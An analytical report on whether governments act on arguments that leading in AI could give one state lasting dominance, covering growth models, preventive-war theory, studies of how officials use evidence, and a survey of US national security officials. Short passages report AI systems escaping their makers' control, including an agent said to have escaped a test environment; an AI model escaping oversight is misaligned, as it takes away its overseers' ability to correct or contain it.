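# Whether governments act on long-run arguments about advanced AI and the concentration of power between states

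## The argument that leading in AI shifts power between states, and what acting on it means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, proving theorems or reading a scan. A handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the strongest systems, called frontier models. Some analysts and some heads of those companies argue that the country in the lead could gain power over every other state, as well as money, and that the others might never win that power back.

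A government that accepted that leading in AI shifts power between states would have to act now on consequences that are years away and that nobody has yet observed. An argument for acting on such consequences is a long-run argument, and political scientists have long asked how often officials act on these. Checking whether they have done so with AI requires a version of the argument specific enough to recognise in a speech, a memo or a budget.

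Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets a lower bar in the center's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026): human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Official texts often use the term without defining it. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. It remains hypothetical. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that many leaders of the top labs think it could arrive within three to five years, but that other researchers doubt it.

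Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. It matters to governments because they can count it and, to some extent, withhold it. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Strategic centralisation occurs when one state or a few come to hold decisive AI capability, and with it power over others.

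### From a research lead to power over other states

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the end state in 2014. An actor holds a decisive strategic advantage, in his definition, once its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Four steps lead there from a lead in AI:

1. AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, and so speed it up.
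2. The developer with the best systems then improves fastest, so a small lead widens.
3. The state where that developer works turns the lead into wealth or military force.
4. Rivals cannot copy the technology, or build their own, before the gap has grown too wide to close.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call belief in this chain the "dominance doctrine". They trace it through the writings of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic; Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. They also point out that its adherents assume, while rarely discussing it at length, that the people who build a superintelligence will be able to control it.

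Aschenbrenner makes the most forceful version of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He focuses on military power and uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his example. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with a lead of roughly 20 to 30 years in military technology, destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because automated scientists would make decades of progress in weapons research in that time. If AI improves itself very quickly, he thinks a lead of months might be enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors would find submarines, small drones would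 sabotage launchers, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors.

The Gulf War shows what happens to an army when its enemy has far more advanced equipment in the field. It is much weaker evidence of how long a state needs to turn an invention in a data centre into tanks, satellites and trained crews. Iraq also had no nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner grants that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that might slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage wouldn't require godlike advances. This is a judgement about how large the margin is, and he offers no measurement to support it.

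### How far AI already speeds up AI research

There is now some evidence for the first step of the chain from inside a leading company. From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with Anthropic's internal data to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

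Its extent is less certain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, a number METR hedged heavily. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. People still run the research and use the models mainly as assistants.

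Two weaknesses bear directly on the argument. First, the index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and it may overstate progress on other tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a widening gap between what AI does on checkable tasks and what it does on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers without hesitation. Second, outsiders have to take METR's word for a good deal, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors.

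AI speeds up AI research by a factor of about two at one company, on work that is easy to score. The dominance argument also depends on each speed-up leading to further ones, and on the leader benefiting more than its pursuers. A study of one company cannot settle whether leads are widening. If every lab doubles its pace, a rival six months behind stays six months behind, although each of those months contains more progress than before.

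### The economic route

A country might also become dominant without threatening anyone, by outgrowing the rest of the world. Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He begins by noting that economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history, with output doubling about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between their economies doesn't change, so an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times its size.

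Davidson argues that AGI could break that pattern because a country could then spend its output on making more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots. That labour would produce more output, which could buy still more labour, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. But if the loop does take hold, the size of a country's economy would start to affect how fast it grows.

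For example, suppose output, Y, grows according to dY/dt = 0.1Y², so its growth rate is always a tenth of Y. Starting from Y₀, output after t years is Y₀ / (1 − 0.1Y₀t). Take one country that starts at 2 and another at 1.

| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio | Ratio if both grow at one constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.11 | 2.25 | 2 |
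| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 1.43 | 3.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 10.00 | 1.67 | 6.00 | 2 |

The two economies grow by the same formula and neither affects the other, yet the larger goes from twice the size of the smaller to six times its size by the fourth year. Its annual growth rate rises from 20% to 100% over that time, while the smaller economy's rises from 10% to about 17%. In the fifth year the formula makes the larger economy infinite, which is impossible, so the formula can hold for a limited period at most.

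The calculation leaves out trade, copying, limits on resources and interference by rivals. Trade alone can reverse the result. For example, a leader might start at 2 and face two countries at 1.25 each. If all three grow separately, after three years the leader has 5 and the others have 2 each. If the two smaller countries trade so closely that they grow as one economy of 2.5, they have 10 together after three years, while the former leader has 5.

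For this reason, Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. He thinks it could still pass half, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution and a comparable rise would put the United States near 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

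No country makes everything it needs, and semiconductor production in particular is spread across many countries, so a leader that cut off trade would damage its own economy. In one of Davidson's scenarios, every economy temporarily loses two thirds of its output, but the leader still has more than half of what remains and resumes growing. Separating gradually would do less damage, and merely threatening to do so might win the leader favourable terms.

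A lead of this kind would not last forever without some further step, because the leader's growth would slow once it reached the limits of technology, and other countries would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader might use the time before then to claim unowned resources, above all in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy falls on the earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

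### What a simulation adds

Davidson's argument rests on one feedback loop. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American policy research organisation RAND, built a model with several. His *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines the term in its title as an early AI lead that reinforces itself until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. The definition depends on whether the leader is able to dominate, regardless of whether it wants to.

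The model follows a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in how much hardware they own. Left alone, a gap in use or hardware shrinks as the follower imitates and invests. Three mechanisms can overpower that tendency:

- **Intelligence explosion:** better AI directly produces better AI, so the quality gap enlarges itself.
- **Development flywheel:** wider use yields experience that improves the AI, and better AI invites wider use.
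- **Hardware reinvestment:** higher income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow wider use and bring in more income.

Sytsma derives an exact condition for the flywheel, which applies when hardware is plentiful. Let β be the effect of use on quality, ρ the effect of quality on use, and λₓ and λ_z the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves. The gaps grow without limit if βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. In one of his illustrations, β and ρ are both 0.9, and λₓ and λ_z are both 0.2 a year. βρ is then 0.81 and λₓλ_z is 0.04, so even a tiny lead compounds, although each gap would fade on its own.

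Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share ranged from 39% to 62%, depending on how long the initial head start lasted and how fast capital could move. In the remaining runs, the economies diverged slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer.

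These shares depend on how Sytsma set up the model, so they can't be read as odds. He drew the parameter for self-improvement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value counts as an intelligence explosion, so five in eight runs were bound to include one. Those runs made up 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. He set the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed would survive imitation by rivals, but that is a guess, and how much of the gain would survive is in dispute. The model also treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour and leaves out alliances, accidents and loss of control. Sytsma presents his results as a guide to which outcomes could follow from which assumptions. They are useful for that purpose because they show that extreme divergence is hard to get without self-improving AI, though not impossible.

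Sytsma's results on timing bear more closely on what governments do. In his model, the follower responds once the leader has become five times richer, by strongly controlling the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to expand its hardware. This prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion and in 12% of cases where one was under way. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. If the model is even roughly right, a state that waits until the consequences are visible has usually waited too long, which is why the case for action is a long-run argument.

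### The main objections

Stokes argues in CNAS's report that the first state to build AGI would not become dominant just by being first. It would have to use AGI in ways that are valuable and cheaper than the alternatives, and sometimes this might not work. He lists five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China: faster economic growth and greater productive capacity, influence over the global information environment, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Not all of these favour the leader. An AI system that escapes control harms its owner too, and a society that loses jobs faster than it can adjust may grow weaker at home.

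History gives this objection some weight. *National Power After AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares a major technology to a change in the environment, which rewards states according to what they already have and how well they adapt. Railways, for example, benefited countries rich in the materials for steel. By that reasoning, the state with the best models might not be the one that gains most from AI.

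Aschenbrenner replies that a state could turn some AI advantages into power with hardly any adaptation. In Situational Awareness he imagines hacking so good that it shuts down an opponent's forces before AI has spread through the economy. That would make the shift in power much faster, but it is conjecture, since nobody has shown this capability at that scale. The argument that an AI lead shifts power survives the objection, but the shift becomes slower and less certain, which gives rivals more time.

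**Followers may catch up easily.** Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to his case. In his Forethought essay, he writes that when OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length, a single published graph made it much easier to build similar systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. When a lab sells access to its model, others can train on the answers, and exporters can't stop buyers from taking robots apart to learn how they work.

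Davidson adds that most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems to, say, German manufacturers. The new machines would then be in Germany. To prevent that, the US government would have to forbid sales that make America richer, against the wishes of its own companies. Davidson thinks such an effort is possible if America and its allies set out together to outgrow authoritarian states, or if a small group seized power and had obedient AI run the economy. He is unsure whether it would succeed.

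Aschenbrenner shares more of this doubt than his conclusions suggest. In 2024 he argued that security at the American labs was so poor that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished models. On both accounts, rivals would be unable to copy in time only if governments stopped them, through secrecy and export controls (rules that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or require a licence for it). A state that believed the argument could be expected to spend money on these measures and accept some loss of goodwill.

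Davidson also considers the worry that a bloc could later split in the same way it formed. If 51 of 100 equal partners can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join in the first place. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country need not fear the problem because its government can stop a breakaway. The first reply seems weaker, since alliances of like-minded states do quarrel over trade.

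**Organisations set the pace.** Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they argue that its effects will depend on how fast people and institutions change. For example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, and patients can't get a cure until regulators approve it and hospitals adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the underlying view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they class AI with electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed societies but remained tools.

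Believers in a fast transition answer that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles, which no one can test until a superintelligence exists. A more modest reply is that slow institutions hold back followers as well as leaders, so they do not by themselves close a gap. They do make it open more slowly, and a gap that opens over 30 years leaves time for imitation, alliances and changes of government that a gap opening over three years does not. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a state would also gain more from reforming its ministries and hospitals than from a few months' lead in model quality.

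### One argument, several policies

Someone who accepts every step of the argument still has to decide what to do about it. According to CNAS (2025), the belief that the first to build superintelligence could gain a permanent advantage has already led to calls for an AGI "Manhattan Project" and for military pre-emption to keep anyone from building superintelligence.

The most direct conclusion from this argument is that a state should race to lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead an alliance of democracies that stays well ahead of China, partly for safety. He argues that a leader with a two-year lead could stop for six months to check its systems, which would be impossible with a lead of two months. He calls hopes for a safety treaty fanciful because each side would fear that the other was about to abandon it and race ahead. He thinks the democracies could offer other states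 a settlement once they had clearly won.

Those who doubt that anyone would stay in control of advanced AI have reason to favor restraint. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine" whose adherents agree with the racers about how fast and how far AI will go, but not that its makers would control it. If a superintelligence would escape its makers, the state that builds it first loses along with everyone else, so every government has reason to want all the others to stop too. The same person can lean toward both racing and restraint. Amodei has written that a temporary lead might become a durable one, but in 2026, after a series of hacking incidents involving AI agents, he called on all frontier labs to slow down voluntarily, as The Indian Express reported.

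The argument gives a state with no frontier lab reason to seek allies or build some capacity of its own. Segal warns that if AI comes to improve itself, middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea will never catch up. They could join the leader's bloc and hope for a share, or pool their efforts as the two smaller economies did in the calculation above. Some essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, propose arrangements between rivals instead. They consider traditional arms control a poor fit for AGI and suggest, among other things, an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

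A government can also combine these policies. Stokes recommends that Washington keep American technology out of China's AI development and rehearse how it might stop China from building AGI, while opening a diplomatic channel with Beijing on the same subject. An observer therefore cannot infer a government's beliefs from its policy. Chip controls, research budgets and summit talks are all consistent with the dominance argument, but present military needs, jobs or trade could also justify each of them.

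### Four questions for each case

To separate governments that acted on the argument from governments that merely did something it would recommend, four questions need answers in every case.

A published essay doesn't show that decision-makers heard the argument. Briefings, letters, testimony and advisers' recollections are better evidence, provided they contain the claim about lasting power between states and not just a general warning that AI is important.

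Officials repeat arguments that suit them, whether or not they believe them, and a speech about winning the AI race may be aimed at voters or a budget committee. Private records are better evidence of belief, and so is a willingness to make sacrifices that only the long-run argument would justify, such as giving up exports or quarrelling with an ally.

*Would they have acted the same way without it?* This is the hardest of the four questions to answer because it concerns something that did not happen. It matters most for policies that people can support for several independent reasons without sharing a forecast. If a measure already had enough support because of its effect on today's weapons, the long-run argument may have changed its timing or scope, or nothing at all. Drafts, rejected alternatives and the order in which reasons appeared can help researchers work out which of these happened.

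*Did the action last?* The argument concerns advantages that build up over years, and according to Davidson, the leader must keep its technology from spreading for as long as the gap is widening. Controls that officials relax after two years, or a programme that loses its funding in the next budget, would not meet that requirement, even if the people who started them believed every step of the argument.

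## When governments respond to distant consequences

Two bodies of theory in political science make different predictions about how governments respond to threats that are years away. International relations scholars who study preventive action expect a state to act early if it believes a rival is about to overtake it. Scholars of domestic politics tend to expect delay, because voters feel the downsides of acting long before they see any benefit. Experiments on officials address the narrower question of how policymakers change their minds.

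### Why a state in decline may act early

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that can roughly guess how a war would end should both prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is a commitment problem. There is a deal that both sides would prefer to war, but one of them would later gain by breaking it, and no higher authority can enforce it. A state that is growing stronger faces this problem. It can promise to keep its demands modest, but the other state knows that it will be able to get more once it is strong.

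A simplified version of Fearon's model shows when the declining state attacks. Two states divide one unit of something valuable, such as territory, in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets both units. The declining state would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second. A war in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.05.

If the declining state attacks at once, it can expect 2p₁ − 0.05. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole unit in the first period. In the second period, the rival will offer p₂ − 0.05, just enough to prevent a war. The declining state therefore attacks if 2p₁ − 0.05 is greater than 1 + p₂ − 0.05. The costs cancel, leaving p₁ − p₂ > 1 − p₁. With p₁ at 0.6, the declining state attacks if it expects its chances to fall by more than 0.4.

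| p₂ | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.05 | Attacks |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.15 | Indifferent |
| 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.25 | Waits |

When p₂ is 0.1, both states could still do better than war. If the rising state gave up 1 unit in the first period and 0.15 in the second, the declining state would get as much as it expects from fighting, and the rising state would get 0.85 instead of the 0.75 it expects from war. But by the second period the declining state could win only 0.05 by fighting, so the rising state would have no reason to hand over 0.15.

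Neither state in this example is mistaken about the other or wants conquest for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. To act on the dominance argument, a government would thus only have to believe that the leader in AI could dictate terms, not that the leader would conquer anyone.

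Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism can produce preventive wars, surprise attacks and wars over strategic territory. In his general condition, bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the amount the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and both states care about the future almost as much as the present. The declining state then fights if Δ, the fall in its chance of winning, satisfies Δ(1 − d) > d. The fall has to exceed 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, and no fall is large enough if war would destroy half.

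Between nuclear powers, d is presumably close to 1. Fearon argues in an essay for Perry World House that AGI will not end nuclear states' ability to destroy each other. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep systems off the network, and an attacker cannot rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. If he is right, a state that falls behind in AI loses less than Aschenbrenner supposes and has little to gain from a preventive war. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so fear of a disarming strike could lead to war even if such a strike is impossible.

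The historical record partly supports the theory. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon himself is more cautious about 1914. In his view, German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army enough to run a serious risk of war, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The preventive motive probably made war more likely in combination with other causes.

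### Doubt, promises and cheaper measures

The declining state in the example knows exactly how far its chances will fall, but no government knows how far AI will reduce its own. Suppose the state thinks p₂ will drop to 0.1 with probability q and otherwise stay at 0.6. If its rival concedes as much as it can, the state does better by attacking only if q is above 80%.

A government needs much less certainty to justify a measure when less is lost by taking it. Suppose an export ban would lose the declining state 0.02 but keep p₂ at 0.3 instead of letting it drop to 0.1. The ban gains 0.2 if the drop was coming and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile once q exceeds 10%. These numbers are invented, but the gap between 80% and 10% shows why a government might restrict chip exports because of an argument it thinks is probably wrong.

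A rival's doubts about whether advanced AI will threaten it could make promises of restraint more effective. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They expect this to be very hard if everyone is certain that America will gain such power. Consequences that would deter America from breaking a promise today may not deter it once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger, and the officials who made the promise may have left office or changed their minds. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. But a rival may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use it to threaten the rival's survival. It may also expect to catch up later. In those cases, a modest increase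 in its confidence in American restraint could be enough to keep it from attacking.

Analysts disagree about how likely competition over advanced AI is to lead to war. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war over AGI is low. They think a state would be more likely to start such a war to protect its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from gaining a monopoly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. The theory alone cannot settle the disagreement, because the answer depends on how large, fast and certain leaders expect the shift in power to be.

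It is also unclear which state is declining. American officials may fear losing their lead, while Chinese officials may fear that the lead will become permanent. The preventive motive can therefore lead both governments to act at the same time, based on different forecasts.

### Why elected governments may wait

In the model, a state is a single person with one set of interests. In a democracy, the officials who would bear the burden of a precaution may be out of office before it proves useful, and voters may never notice that it prevented a disaster.

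Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, so a government acting purely in the public interest would spend much more on it than a government seeking votes.

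Voters may be less short-sighted than this suggests. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study in *Political Behavior* of how personal experience of disasters and knowledge of policy affect support for preparedness. In the study, opposition seemed to come from missing information or misconceptions rather than a lack of experience. If so, a government could win support by explaining what the money buys. Explaining this is easier for floods, which have happened many times and whose damage insurers can count, than for a shift in world power that has never happened.

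Governments sometimes make long-term investments. In his 2011 book *Governing for the Long Term*, a study of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States, the political scientist Alan Jacobs argued that three conditions must hold for them to do so. Leaders must be reasonably safe from punishment at the next election, they must expect the investment to bring society large benefits later, and they must have institutions that let them impose the cost on groups that resist it. A long-run argument matters most to the second condition, because even a minister with a safe seat has no reason to spend political capital on an investment if they doubt the benefits will arrive.

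John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, first published in 1984, explains when governments take up a proposal. It describes problems, proposals and politics as three streams that run mostly independently. Specialists may spend years refining a proposal that no minister wants. A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing and the political mood is favourable, and advocates who have a proposal ready can then attach it to the problem. A sudden, visible event such as a plane crash, which Kingdon calls a focusing event, often opens the window. On this account, a good argument about distant consequences could circulate for a decade without effect and then shape policy within weeks because an outside event opened a window.

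How far these obstacles apply to AI depends on the policy. Export controls mostly cost chip companies money, and few voters would notice them, but a large public research programme depends on a budget vote every year. Powell also considers a state divided into factions and finds that domestic politics can make conflict more or less likely. If fighting and winning help a faction stay in power, it may choose a war that the state as a whole would be better off avoiding. Similarly, a government might exaggerate a foreign AI threat for domestic political gain.

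### What officials do with evidence

Both kinds of theory depend on what officials believe, and experiments show how evidence changes those beliefs. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with municipal leaders in Brazil. In the first, 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They then offered lottery tickets for a trip to the United States in exchange for seeing the result of an earlier trial. The average offer was worth about $36.

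Officials who saw a trial's result moved their estimates toward it, and moved them further if the trial was large. About a quarter, however, did not change their estimates at all. Officials gave trials from developing countries no more weight than American ones, although those countries were closer to Brazil in income. They showed little sign of favouring results that confirmed what they already thought.

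The second experiment tested whether information changes policy. At a convention attended by the mayors of 1,818 municipalities, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked. About 38% of the invited mayors came. When the researchers surveyed the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, 32% of the control group were sending reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability of sending them by 10 percentage points, which implies that being invited raised it by about four on average.

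Mayors who could not run again were as likely to adopt the letters as mayors who could. This is weak evidence about short-termism, because the letters cost almost nothing and bring in money quickly. The effect might also come partly from reminding mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem, although they did not make more use of financial incentives to pay, another common policy. The mayors also heard the evidence from an organisation they trusted.

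Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, examined the quality of officials' reasoning by surveying 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid agencies. Before seeing any results, policymakers expected development programmes to have larger effects than researchers did, and they were more certain of their estimates, although they knew less about the programmes.

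Each respondent then spread probabilities over the possible effects of an imaginary programme, such as free school meals. Vivalt and Coville showed them imaginary new results, either better or worse than they had expected, with wide margins of error, narrow ones or none. They compared the revised estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining old beliefs with new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (new result − old estimate)

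Here k is the variance of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the new result. If both variances are 4, k is 0.5 and the estimate should move halfway to the new result. If the new result is less precise, with a variance of 36 instead of 4, k is 0.1 and the estimate should move a tenth of the way.

Respondents departed from the rule by changing their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and by paying too little attention to the margin of error. Together these biases could lead them to expect effects almost 10% larger than the rule would give. Their ranges for the true effect were also 31% too narrow. Policymakers were no more biased than researchers. Both groups reasoned better when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of margins of error. Other experimenters have had some success with training and group deliberation.

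### From measured programmes to futures nobody has seen

The experiments show that officials can accept an argument and act on it, at least when the action is cheap and someone has already measured the effect. A mayor who doubts that reminder letters work can look at a trial, but no trial has tested whether leading in AI confers lasting power. Officials therefore have no past result to put into the formula, and nobody knows the variance of a forecast about a world with superintelligence.

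Officials might ignore such a forecast. Vivalt and Coville's results suggest that they could also make the opposite mistake and treat a vague but confident forecast almost as if it were a precise finding. Their experiment cannot settle which is more likely, because it concerned programmes for which a larger effect was good news, and officials may treat news about threats differently. Evidence can still bear on parts of the argument, as METR's measurements at Anthropic do on its first step.

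In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) use history to argue against relying on long-term technology forecasts at all. They say the disagreement over whether AI will transform society is mainly about how history works, which technical knowledge cannot settle. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed a "law of acceleration" extrapolated from the rate at which coal output doubled. By 1909 he was predicting that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

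Forecasters can also be too cautious about growth. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off, to the spread of the internet, and expected use to settle at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put American internet use at around 92% and still rising.

The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like unlimited exponential growth. Suppose one quantity starts at 1 and doubles at every step, and another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After three steps the first is 8 and the second is 7.9. After ten they are 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen they are 32,768 and 970. Someone who had seen only the first three steps could not tell the curves apart, and if they chose the wrong one, their forecast for step fifteen would be off by a factor of more than 30. Modis and the futurist Ray Kurzweil have argued for years about which kind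 of curve describes technology as a whole.

Fisher and Severini say that surveys of experts have the same problem. Bostrom relied on such surveys when he estimated that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. Only 31% of the people asked in one of them responded, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had organised. People who think AGI is worth discussing were probably more likely to attend the conferences and answer the surveys.

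This criticism is strongest against anyone who calls a particular future inevitable. It is weaker against someone who gives AGI a 20% chance within ten years, because a government may reasonably take precautions against that. Waiting also depends on a forecast that nothing irreversible will happen in the meantime, and Fisher and Severini's own examples include a forecaster who underestimated change. Their paper also predates METR's study, which replaces part of a philosophical dispute with a measurement.

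Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in AGI can help to bring it about, because states and companies that expect a rival to build it first will speed up their own work. The accuracy of a forecast is therefore only partly relevant to explaining government behaviour, since a government can act on a wrong forecast and affect what happens by doing so.

### Conditions that should make action more likely

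Preventive-action theory predicts that governments will act when officials expect a large and fast shift in power, think it would be hard to reverse, and see no way for the rival to commit itself to restraint. It also predicts that governments will prefer measures that require much less sacrifice than war. Officials should express concern in private discussions before there is any public alarm, because they have a reason to act while their country is still ahead.

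Research on short-termism gives more weight to who bears the costs. Governments should be more likely to act if the costs fall on a few companies or on foreigners, if leaders are safe from voters or can work in secret, and if a proposal is already drafted when a focusing event draws attention to the issue. Under these conditions, a proposal based on the long-run argument might win votes because of a more immediate problem. Measures that need new money every year should be the hardest to sustain.

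The experiments suggest that an argument's influence also depends on who delivers it and whether officials can check any part of it. A trusted adviser with a measured result and a simple, cheap remedy should have more influence than an outsider with a forecast and an expensive plan.

Both theories imply that the most common response to the dominance argument should be robust policies, which people can support without sharing a forecast. An official who gives the argument a 10% chance of being right can back the same policy as a colleague who gives it 90%. Measures that require large sacrifices and make sense only if the forecast is true should be much rarer, especially before any focusing event.

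## What American national security officials believe about advanced AI

Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 people with experience in national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *AI and the Future of National Security* that 87% of respondents worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, almost half had served in the Defense Department and a third in the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council. The group included former under secretaries and retired generals. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, supported the survey. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

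### When they expect AGI, and whether people will control it

IST defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The respondents' median date for such systems was 2032, and 63% expected them by that year and 80% by 2035. Their median date for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty respondents thought AGI would never lead to it.

These dates are earlier than many AI researchers have given. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, which may explain the difference better than the respondents' profession does.

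IST asked respondents for the years by which they thought AGI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Nineteen gave dates in an impossible order, for example with the 90% year before the 50% year. IST corrected two obvious reversals and discarded the 10% and 90% dates of the other 17. About one in six respondents therefore had trouble expressing a range, which is a reason not to rely on the exact year.

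IST also asked respondents how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters at both ends, so few respondents held a view close to the median. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) reports that Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were very confident this would happen, but a median of 33% does not support that claim.

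Respondents may also have had different events in mind. "Outside human control" could describe an AI agent that temporarily escapes a company's test environment, as one of OpenAI's did around the time the survey closed, or a superintelligence that nobody can ever switch off. Other answers suggest that many respondents were thinking of something closer to a temporary escape. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

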